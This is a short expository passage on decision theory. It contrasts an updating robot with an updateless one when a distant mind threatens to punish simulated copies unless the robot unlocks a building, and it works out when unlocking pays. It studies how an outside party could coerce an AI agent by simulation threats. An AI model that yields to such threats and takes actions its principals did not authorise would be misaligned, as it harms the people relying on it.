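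An updateless agent can reduce the incentive to simulate it. Suppose a distant mind threatens to run 99 simulations of the robot and deduct 1 point from each one that refuses to unlock the building. The robot loses 20 points if it unlocks the real building and nothing if it unlocks a simulated one. An updating robot that is 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation expects to lose 0.99 points by refusing and 0.2 by unlocking, so it unlocks. An updateless robot that counts every copy's points considers how the distant mind would respond to its rule. If the mind runs simulations only when they would get the robot to unlock the building, a robot that always refuses is not simulated and loses nothing.

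The updateless robot still has to guess how likely the mind is to run the simulations anyway. If that probability is $q$, refusing loses $99q$ points on average and unlocking loses 20, so the robot should unlock when $q$ is above about 20 per cent. It has to get $q$ from its prior, and a simulation good enough to be worth running would give it no evidence to correct a wrong estimate.
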